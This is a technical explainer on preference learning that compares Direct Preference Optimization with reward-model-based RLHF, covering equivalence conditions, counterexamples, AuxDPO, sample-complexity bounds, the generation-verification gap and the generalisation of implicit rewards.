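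Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, avoid the extra assumption by matching the classes differently. They assume that the reward model can represent the functions $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for policies π in Π, up to a constant shift, and no others. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the two methods then perform equally well, even when the reward class lacks the true reward and the policy class lacks the ideal policy. They also prove that both methods reach the ideal policy if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the ideal policy, whether or not the classes match.

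The two methods are thus guaranteed to give the same result when the reward and policy classes match, though that result may be wrong. When both classes are realizable, the result is guaranteed to be right. If neither condition holds, either method can do better than the other. In practice, developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. This makes the classes similar, but a reward model scores the whole response at once, while a policy has to assign probabilities one token at a time.

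Swamy and colleagues say that the two methods have the same set of optima however little data there is. Suppose people compare only A and B in the earlier example. Their choices make A 2.72 times as probable as B but leave C's probability open, so 0.09 and 0.9 fit equally well. A reward model can also give C any reward and still fit the data, so one run of each method may well reach different optima. If A won every recorded comparison with B, neither method has an optimum, because the fit keeps improving as A's lead grows.

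### Does the reference policy have to be good?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires that the reference policy not favour rejected responses too strongly. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and the reference policy chooses A 10% of the time. A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 1. People prefer A 73% of the time, yet the best policy under the penalised objective chooses A only 23% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and the two-stage method optimise different objectives in such cases.

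Yang and colleagues calculate the best policy correctly, but their conclusion does not follow. When the data reflect the 73% preference, DPO's loss is also lowest when A has a probability of 23%. A theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) supports this. Given the true proportion of choices for a pair, Bradley-Terry preferences and a sufficiently expressive model, the optimum of either method satisfies the same condition. The theorem sets no minimum quality for the reference policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method can also prefer the rejected response, and call this the optimal trade-off. Their example is therefore a criticism of the objective that both methods share. Reducing β to 0.45 would be just enough to make A the more probable response.

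### When training misses the optimum

Exact optimisation is a strong assumption. Rafailov and colleagues tested it by training a small language model, GPT-2-large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both parts of the objective, reward and divergence. They compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for the second stage. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

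No method can beat an exact optimiser at its own objective, so the PPO runs on the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum. Those runs used the classifier itself as the reward, so their loss to DPO cannot be explained by a weak reward model, as Shi and colleagues suggest. The experiment shows a failure of two PPO implementations on one small task, and better tuning might have reduced the gap.

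### Can a reward model add information?

Swamy and colleagues also make an argument from information theory that does not depend on matching classes. In the two-stage method, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model, which in turn learns about them only through the comparisons. The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information the data hold about their source. If $P$ is people's preferences, $D$ the comparisons, $\hat r$ the fitted reward and $\hat\pi$ the final policy, then

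$$I(P;\hat\pi) \le I(P;\hat r) \le I(P;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Passing the data through a reward model can therefore lose information but cannot create any. For example, a reward model that could score only the length of a response would lose the information about accuracy in people's comparisons, and no amount of training in the second stage could recover it.

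The second stage generates new responses and scores them with the reward model, but these scores contain no new human judgements. With unlimited computing power, one could calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling any responses.

The inequality limits the information available but does not account for the computation needed to use it. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them may take a huge amount of computation. The argument also applies only if the methods start with the same information. Building the reward model from a larger pretrained network adds information that the comparisons do not contain. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, two-stage training did better even with the same data and starting network, so extra information cannot explain its advantage there.

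### What the policy encodes token by token

So far the policy has chosen a whole response at once. A language model actually produces one token at a time, and the value of an early token depends on what can follow it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation at this level. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and $s'$ is the state after adding it. If $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total of future rewards minus penalties from state $s$, the best policy satisfies

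$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

A token's log ratio contains its immediate reward plus the change in future value. The value comes from working backwards from the end of the response, where it is zero:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s')}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a visitor asks the way to a museum, and the model can give four answers: "Turn left" (reward 2), "Turn right" (0), "Ask someone" (1) and "Ask anyone" (1). The reward arrives only after the second word. With β at 1 and a reference policy that gives each available word equal probability, the value is 1.24 at the prompt, 1.43 after "Turn" and 1 after "Ask". Although "Turn" itself gets no reward, its log ratio is 1.43 − 1.24 = 0.19, and the best policy starts with it 61% of the time.

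For "left", the log ratio is 2 − 1.43 = 0.57. The two log ratios add up to 0.76, which is the reward, 2, minus the value at the prompt. This starting value plays the same role as the earlier $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels when we compare two complete responses to the same prompt.

The policy's target depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. Suppose the reference policy followed "Turn" with "left" only 10% of the time. The value after "Turn" would drop to 0.49, and the best policy would start with "Turn" only 38% of the time. The four rewards would not change, so a reward model would still learn the same function. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy harder to learn than the reward model.

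Converting a policy into a reward is also much easier than converting a reward into a policy. Adding up a response's log ratios under the policy gives its implicit reward. Going from a reward to a policy requires the future value of every partial response, and finding those values is the reinforcement-learning problem that DPO was meant to avoid.

The implicit rewards for single tokens may differ from the rewards people had in mind. In the example, "Turn" and "left" have implicit rewards of 0.19 and 0.57, while the true rewards are 0 and 2. Both sets predict the same choices between complete answers. The implicit rewards are advantages, since they measure each token against the value already available, and a good response can have a negative total. Rafailov and colleagues show that once the trained policy moves away from the reference policy, the average implicit reward of the reference policy's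 responses must be negative. If developers first train the reference policy on the preferred responses, as they often do, DPO should make even those responses less probable on average, which practitioners had observed.

If a DPO policy's probabilities encode future value, searching for more probable responses should also find better ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts, using beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at each step. They measured the model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the dataset's preferred ones. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. Beam search can help ordinary language models too, so the improvement is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

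### The conditions for agreement

The following conditions together ensure that both methods reach the same policy, and that it is the ideal one:

1. Bradley-Terry preferences: people choose as that model predicts, so $Z(x)$ cancels. If people choose differently, both methods fit the same wrong model of choice.
2. Realizable classes: the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy network can represent the ideal policy.
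3. Coverage: the comparisons link all the responses that a trained policy might give, directly or through a chain such as A with B and B with C. There must also be enough of them to reveal how often people prefer each response.
4. Exact optimisation: training reaches the best possible value of the DPO loss, the reward model's loss and the penalised objective.
5. No chance in the environment: the state and the action completely determine the next state, as they do when a model appends a token. If luck also affects the next state, then $V^*(s')$ varies with luck while the probability of the action does not, so the token-level equation no longer holds.

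## What goes wrong when the model cannot represent the ideal policy?

The two-stage method and DPO are both guaranteed to reach the ideal policy only if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the ideal policy. Real networks may not meet this condition. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, so training cannot set every probability separately.

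Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward model can represent the true reward, the assumption that the policy network can represent the ideal policy, or both. They still assume Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each policy by the penalised objective under the true reward.

| What the networks can represent | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward and the ideal policy | Both methods reach the ideal policy. | Each fits people's choices exactly. |
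| Only the true reward | The two-stage method finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO never does better and can do worse, even with fresh comparisons. | The second stage maximises the true objective. DPO looks for the closest fit to people's choices, which may be a different policy. |
| Only the ideal policy | DPO reaches the ideal policy. The two-stage method never does better and can do worse. | The second stage maximises a wrong reward. |
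| Neither | The methods tie if the reward and policy classes match. Otherwise either can win. | The result depends on whether the explicit or the implicit reward leads to the better policy. |

### When only the reward model is adequate

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the policy network has a single adjustable number, θ. It gives A, B and C probabilities in the proportions

$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1.$$

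At θ = 0, which is the reference policy, each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. The probability of C always stays between the other two.

In one of Shi and colleagues' proofs, A and B both have a reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, β is 1, and θ can range from −2 to 2. The ideal policy would split nearly all the probability between A and B, but this network cannot do that because it can make C less probable only by making A or B less probable too. At θ = 2, A has a probability of 87% and C has a probability of 12%, and the policy scores 9.9, compared with 8 for the reference policy. The two-stage method learns the true reward, searches the available policies for the highest score, and ends at θ = 2 or its mirror image, θ = −2.

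DPO stays at θ = 0. People choose A over B half the time, but the implicit rewards at θ = 2 predict that they will choose A 98% of the time. That error makes the DPO loss worse, although dropping one of two equally good responses barely worsens the true objective. Comparisons between A and C push θ up, and those between B and C push it down by the same amount, so they cancel out. The final policy gives C a third of the time, even though people almost never choose it.

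Collecting fresh comparisons does not solve the problem here. In online DPO, people compare responses that the current policy has just produced, so the data change with the policy. PILAF, a sampling scheme from Shi and colleagues, picks pairs so that the DPO loss closely approximates the true objective. The approximation is good only when the implicit rewards are close to the true ones, and no value of θ brings them close in this case. When training starts at θ = 2, comparisons of A with B push θ toward 0 more than six times as strongly as comparisons of A with C push it away, and θ returns to 0.

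### When only the policy network is adequate

In the same example, the result reverses if the policy can take any probabilities but the reward model is restricted so that C's reward is always the average of A's and B's. The best fit to people's choices then gives all three responses the same reward. With a constant reward, the second stage keeps the reference policy, so C's probability stays at one third. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and reduces C's probability to about three in a million.

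Developers sometimes pair a small reward model with a much larger policy. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system whose reward model had 6 billion parameters and whose policy had 175 billion. But the sizes alone do not show which network is inadequate, because the policy has the harder function to learn and may need to be larger.

### When neither is adequate

If neither network is adequate and the classes do not match, a mistake in the reward model can lead to a better policy than DPO finds. In another proof, A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The only reward function the reward model can represent wrongly rates A above B. The second stage therefore favours A, which happens to make C less probable, and scores 0.73. DPO stays at the reference policy and scores 0.67.

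A more flexible reward model can also make the result worse. In the example that proves this, the reward model ranks the responses correctly but doubles the gap between good and bad ones, so the second stage moves the policy too far. The resulting loss is less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. These proofs show that either method can do better, but not that the difference is large enough to matter.

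When the classes match, online DPO can beat both methods. One example is the same one-number policy, now with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and a reward model with the same restriction. On a fixed, balanced dataset, both methods stop at θ ≈ 0.76, with an average reward of 15.8. They go no further because raising θ makes B less probable than C, which conflicts with the comparisons of B with C. Under online DPO, these comparisons become rare because B becomes rare as A becomes common. Training therefore continues to θ = 2, where the average reward is 21.

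This comparison favours online DPO because only online DPO receives new human judgements. The two-stage method can also collect new judgements, as Christiano and colleagues' original system did.

### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues also tested the four cases on GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety and helpfulness of answers, and an existing model that scores harmlessness served as the true reward. The team weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer. They compared the two-stage method with online DPO, running every experiment with three random seeds.

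The two-stage method did better than DPO when the reward was perfect and the policy was weakened. DPO did better when the reward model was weakened and the policy was fully trainable, and also when both were weak. The team attributes this last result to an especially weak reward model.

Theory predicts that the two-stage method and online DPO will reach the same final policy when neither is weakened. But the two-stage method increasingly outperformed online DPO as the team raised the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 and then 4. This is probably because online DPO's loss only approximates the true objective, and the error can grow with the size of the rewards.

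These results fit the theory, but the tests are small and do not isolate the effect of what each network can represent. Nobody checked whether the fully trainable GPT-2-large could represent the ideal policy. In the tests with a perfect reward, the two-stage method was given the true reward and did not have to learn it from comparisons. In the tests with a weak reward model, the reward model learned from a fixed dataset, while DPO received labels based on the true reward for fresh responses. The two-stage method may therefore have done worse because its reward model had less information, and not only because most of that model's layers were frozen. The second stage also used a regression loss instead of PPO, and the team did little tuning.

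### How the mix of comparisons can reverse a preference

In the examples so far, DPO at worst failed to improve on the reference policy. It can also make the policy worse, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show. They first prove that DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. For a single prompt, DPO minimises

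$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}(\theta)\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that people choose $i$, and $p_{ij}(\theta)$ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. If the policy network can represent the ideal policy, every term can be zero and the weights make no difference. Otherwise the weights decide which errors DPO accepts.

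Their counterexample uses the one-number policy with rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The reference policy has an average reward of 1. The ideal order is B, A, C, but C's probability always lies between the other two, so no value of θ produces that order. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant, and the three pairs call for incompatible values:

- A and B: their rewards differ by −1, so 2θ should be −1 and θ should be −0.5.
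- B and C: their rewards differ by 2, so −θ should be 2 and θ should be −2.
- A and C: their rewards differ by 1, so θ should be 1.

The comparisons between A and C correctly rank A above C. But the network can fit them only by raising θ, which makes B, the best response, less probable. If these comparisons dominate the data, DPO raises θ anyway.

Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with two mixes of comparisons. The table also includes AuxDPO, their proposed repair.

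| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Method | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reference policy | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 5, 5, 50 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | AuxDPO | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced mix, DPO makes the second-best response the most probable and the best response the least probable. Two variants of DPO, IPO and DPOP, also reduce the average reward, to 0.97. More comparisons in the same proportions would not help, because the optimum would stay the same. Better coverage would not help either, because the reference policy already gives every response a probability of one third.

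A less extreme mix than 5, 5, 50 can also make the policy worse. With five comparisons of each of the other two pairs, 19 comparisons of A with C are enough to make θ positive, and any positive θ reduces the average reward below 1. If developers instead drew the pairs from this reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve the policy. The danger is greater when developers reuse comparisons that someone else collected.

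If the reward model can represent the true reward, the two-stage method cannot select a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy is among the policies it searches and incurs no penalty. If the reward model had the same restriction as the policy, this guarantee would no longer hold, and the two-stage method would make the same mistake as DPO.

### AuxDPO

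AuxDPO relies on the fact that the second stage ignores part of the reward. When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference policy. In the example, a small increase in θ makes A more probable and B less probable by almost the same amount, and hardly affects C. Only the difference between A's and B's rewards then influences the best value of θ, which is approximately

$$\theta \approx \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{2\beta}.$$

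Adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B leaves this value unchanged, even though it alters how both compare with C.

AuxDPO gives each response an extra variable, δ, and adds it to the implicit reward when predicting people's choices. It restricts these variables to changes that the second stage would ignore, which here means that δ must be the same for A and B. With β = 1 and θ = −0.5, the numbers for A, B and C are

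$$\underbrace{(-0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0)}_{\text{implicit reward}} + \underbrace{(1.5,\; 1.5,\; 0)}_{\delta} = \underbrace{(1,\; 2,\; 0)}_{\text{true reward}}.$$

The sum fits all three pairs exactly, so the mix of comparisons no longer affects θ. After training, the developer keeps the policy and discards δ.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the two-stage policy, to any desired accuracy, if β is large enough. The DPO results in the table correspond to β = 1, which is not large here. At that value, the best available policy has θ ≈ −1 and an average reward of 1.42, and AuxDPO gets only about halfway to it. They also say that AuxDPO keeps the correct order, but it gives C a higher probability than A, as must any policy in this example that makes B the most likely.

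For language models, AuxDPO stores two extra variables per comparison, one for each response. Let $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \delta_w - \delta_l\big),$$

plus a penalty if the δ values would influence the second stage. A model with 8 billion parameters can adjust its behaviour in so many ways that δ = 0 may be the only exact solution for the responses in the data, and AuxDPO would then be the same as DPO. To avoid this, the team applies the penalty to one small batch at a time and adds a term that keeps δ away from zero. The theorem does not cover this version.

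AuxDPO nevertheless outperformed DPO in all 12 tests across three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After AuxDPO training on a general set of comparisons, the largest model answered 39% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 27% after DPO and 25% before training. But AuxDPO used 82 gigabytes of memory on most of the processors, compared with 29 for DPO. The experiments did not include the two-stage method, so they do not show whether AuxDPO matches it on language models.

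### Do the extra variables amount to a reward model?

In the three-response example, the sum of AuxDPO's implicit reward and δ exactly equals the true reward. AuxDPO prevents the reversal by learning a reward function that the policy alone cannot encode, which DPO does not do.

But δ is a table with one entry for each response in the data. Unlike an explicit reward model, it cannot score new responses, so it cannot be used to train another policy. AuxDPO does not need a separate reinforcement learning stage. When the policy network is too limited to represent the ideal policy, the advantage of the two-stage method therefore comes from recording people's preferences separately from the policy. A separate reward network can do this, but for policies close to the reference policy, a table of corrections can be enough.

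## Is a reward function easier to learn than the behaviour it calls for?

The guarantees so far assume unlimited comparisons. With a limited number, the two-stage method has an advantage if the reward takes fewer comparisons to learn than the policy does. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. To learn an accurate reward, a model only needs comparisons showing that people prefer a route that reaches the exit without going through a wall over one that doesn't. To learn the best policy directly, it needs comparisons that show the best direction in every cell.

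### How many comparisons does each method need?

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied a simple case. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of a response, the policy's log-probabilities come from a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, and both classes are realizable. Shi and colleagues restate the resulting bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy. With $n$ comparisons and a fixed β, and leaving aside an error that both methods share, the bounds are of order

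$$\sqrt{d_R/n}\;\;\text{(two-stage)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d_P/n\;\;\text{(DPO)}.$$

With 1,000 features of each kind and constants ignored, the bounds at 250 comparisons are 2 for the two-stage method and 4 for DPO. At 4,000 comparisons they are 0.5 and 0.25, so DPO has the smaller bound. If the reward had only 100 features, DPO would need more than 10,000 comparisons to have the smaller bound. Nika and colleagues think that language models usually have too few comparisons for DPO to gain an advantage. But an upper bound only limits how badly a method can do, so comparing them does not prove that either method does better.

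Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, in an example where the reward model and the policy have the same number of features. A response has two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. The first token has $d$ features, but people care about only $k$ of them. The true reward is

$$r(a,b) = \beta\,\big[\,w \cdot \psi(a) + \psi_1(a,b)\,\big],$$

where $\psi(a)$ lists the features of the first token, the weights $w$ are zero for all but $k$ of those features, and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is a single feature of the complete response. A reward model has to find the $k$ weights that are not zero. The policy has a harder target, because the best probability for the first token satisfies

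$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = w \cdot \psi(a) + \log \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid a)\, e^{\psi_1(a,b)} - \log Z.$$

The sum over $b$ measures the value of what can follow $a$, as in the museum example. It depends on what the reference policy would generate after each first token, so it can involve all $d$ features even though people care about only $k$. In that case, DPO has to learn $d$ weights.

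The error in the theorem is the average squared mistake in the reward difference between two compared responses. With $n$ comparisons, a suitable method of fitting the reward model reduces the error to order $k \log d / n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, whatever procedure estimates the policy. With $d$ at 1,000, $k$ at 10 and a million comparisons, and again ignoring constants, the error is 0.00007 for the reward model and 0.001 for DPO, a 14-fold difference.

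The proof assumes that the weights for the second token are known, and it does not extend directly to three or more tokens. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which is why the example needs a million comparisons.

The proven advantage also depends on a slow fitting procedure. To reach $k \log d / n$, the procedure must find the best set of at most $k$ features, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. A faster procedure penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. In the example, that is 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO, and it is worse than DPO's figure wherever the lower bound applies.

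The advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), who found effective reward models in which $k$ was 4.2% to 7.5% of $d$. With 1,000 features, those shares would shrink the 14-fold difference to between 2-fold and 3.5-fold. The difference disappears if the policy instead chooses a whole response in one step and the reward and the log-probabilities are linear in the same features, because the reward model and DPO then have the same weights to learn.

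In a small experiment, the team trained explicit reward models and DPO policies from GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, each recording which of two answers was better or which was safer. As the sample shrank, the explicit reward models outperformed the DPO policies' implicit rewards on both criteria. This agrees with the theory, but the team did not check whether the true reward depended on few features, so something else may have made the explicit reward models more accurate.

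Feedback that is more informative than comparisons would reduce the number of judgements either method needs. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons of the two. If people rated both responses instead, and the difference between their ratings varied around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, 100 pairs of ratings would be enough, provided that people used the scale consistently. DPO can use ratings too, by training the two implicit rewards to differ by the rated amount, but its policy still has to learn the value of what can follow each token.

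### Two routes with the same data and the same optimiser

Swamy and colleagues tested the two methods on a task where people had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate existing summaries, which gave the starting policy. The two routes then divided:

1. In the direct route, DPO trained the starting policy on about 93,000 human comparisons.
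2. In the two-stage route, an explicit reward model learned from the same comparisons. It began as a copy of the starting policy, with one linear layer added to output a score. The starting policy then wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst of each 25.

The second stage therefore used DPO instead of PPO. Both routes used the same optimiser, with the same settings and number of training steps, and only the pairs of summaries differed. No person judged the new summaries, unlike in the online DPO described earlier.

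GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test posts. The two-stage policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO's, and this gap stayed about the same when the team trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO. A round of training on newly ranked summaries helped that policy more than a second pass through the human comparisons. The advantage is unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o, because the policies ranked in the same order when the team scored them on the training objective itself. The team also spent a long time tuning the DPO baseline and got better scores than earlier papers had reported.

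### Explanations that fall short

The equivalence theorems predict no gap when the reward and policy classes match, as they nearly do here. One of the six explanations Swamy and colleagues consider is that a policy learns more from feedback on its own current responses. Their argument from information theory counts against this, because the reward model's feedback contains no new human judgements.

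DPO may also fail to keep the policy near the reference policy on responses that the data do not cover. Several findings suggest that this failure does not fully explain the gap. In earlier experiments, adding an explicit divergence penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but did not close it. SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Both routes in the Pythia experiment used the same form of penalty.

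The direct route may face a harder optimisation problem. The shared optimiser makes this less likely, but redundant data can still reduce the computation needed, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier to solve even when the original numbers already determine the solution. To test this, the team added posts from the first training stage, which nearly tripled the number of machine-ranked pairs. The win rate hardly changed. This suggests that adding more redundant pairs doesn't help, although the original pairs may already have provided most of any benefit.

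A reward model might instead make better use of varied data. The human comparisons involved summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the starting policy wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. A round of training with the reward model still improved the policy that DPO had produced. But when both methods began from the starting policy, they did about equally well. The researchers find this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. The similar results suggest that part of the original gap came from training DPO on other policies' summaries.

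The fifth explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Lin, Seto and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an ordinary reward model. Their experiment changed two things at once, because DPO's reward is both a sum over tokens and relative to a reference policy. Swamy and colleagues separated these by adding a third model, a policy trained on human comparisons without a reference policy. On held-out human comparisons, the explicit reward model predicted people's choices best, the policy without a reference came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last.

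The team then had each model pick the best of $N$ new summaries, and as $N$ grew, the win rates of the chosen summaries came to follow the same order. So explicit reward models generalised better, but that is part of what needs explaining, because all three models started from the same network and learned from the same data, and the difference was already present on familiar kinds of summaries.

### The generation-verification gap

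Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, the generation-verification gap. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than completing one, and a function that recognises a good summary may likewise be simpler than a policy that writes one. The explanation also holds only if neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. They list several theories of why this might be so, but their explanation does not depend on any one of them.

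If both conditions hold, a limited number of comparisons can be enough to find a simple reward function. The second stage then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search all the policies the network can represent. The team proves that, if the networks can represent the functions involved, the two-stage method gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly within the smaller set of policies. It is not clear how to confine DPO to that set without learning a reward first.

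This is compatible with the equivalence theorems. When comparisons are few, the two methods share many optima. A bias towards simple functions can then lead a reward model and a policy to different optima, because one that is simple to express as a reward function may be complicated to express as a policy, and vice versa.

The team looked for evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of $N$ summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. If this explains the two-stage advantage, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Two further experiments tested this prediction.

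The first experiment made the writing task easier by having the models summarise each post in two words. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. With so few decisions, a policy has almost no future value to learn, as in the one-step case where the advantage Shi and colleagues found disappears. Training with the reward model improved the DPO policy's win rate by about 1 percentage point at most on 6,000 posts.

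The second made judging harder by changing the reward to ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in one particular reference summary. A reward model would need to store the reference summary for every post to compute this score, and a policy with that information could copy the summary out. Training with the learned reward model gave no improvement over DPO. A second pass of DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

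Both results agree with the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries leave less room for one policy to be better than another, and they leave fewer responses for the comparisons to cover. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have failed simply because it was inaccurate, since it cannot know the reference summary for a post it has not seen. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against the idea that the reward function is easier to learn than against the other five explanations. That idea also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but they saw no sign of this in the amounts they had. They infer that learning to write summaries directly would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

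### Can a policy rank answers correctly without being able to produce them?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They prove that a policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. This contradicts a natural reading of the generation-verification gap, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the policy has to learn both.

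Suppose a question is so hard that the reference policy answers it correctly once in a billion attempts. Take β = 1, multiply the probability of every correct answer by 7.4, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct answer is now higher than that of every incorrect answer by $\log 7.4$, or 2. The new policy therefore ranks every such pair correctly, yet it produces a correct answer only about seven times in a billion. In general, an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ even if

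$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

The policy in this example is also ideal under a reward of 2 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. A perfect two-stage method with the same β would produce it too. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it or how many comparisons that would take.

To test whether training can produce a model that recognises correct answers but cannot generate them, researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but most computer scientists believe no fast method can find a Hamiltonian cycle in every network that has one. The researchers trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one from Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes in which only one was a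 Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the right route 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

### Sensitivity to the exact words

Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards are less accurate because they depend more on the exact words of a response. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes the prompt and the whole response. Let $h(y)$ be the representation of response $y$. If the representations stay fixed, one training step on a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ changes the reward of another response by an amount proportional to

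$$h(y) \cdot \big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big).$$

Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the reward of one usually raises the reward of the others.

An implicit reward, by contrast, may not generalise to responses outside the preference data. Suppose the responses are single words, people prefer "Yes" to "No", and the network has a separate set of output weights for each word. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so training changes only the weights for those two words. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" change by the same factor, which leaves their implicit rewards equal, so the implicit reward ranks them no better than chance, however long training continues. An explicit reward model ranks them correctly if the representations of agreement and disagreement differ consistently.

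The proof assumes one-token responses and fixed representations. With longer responses, the effect can be worse than chance. Raising the probability of one word at a given point lowers the probability of the alternatives, which often include its synonyms.

To test this, the team wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained small language models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the replies, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, almost always ranking disagreement above agreement.

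The team designed this test to expose the problem, with only eight replies in the training data. They also trained rewards on two ordinary datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
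| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The result on the different maths dataset, which Razin and colleagues classify as a change of wording, supports their explanation most strongly. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped from near-perfect to almost chance, while the explicit reward's did not drop at all. The chat results are less clear. If sensitivity to wording were the main cause of the gap between the two rewards, paraphrase and translation should have widened it, but it narrowed from 10.6 points to 6.3. Razin and colleagues argue that new examples from the same dataset already differ in wording from the training examples,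 which would explain the initial gap but not why it narrowed.

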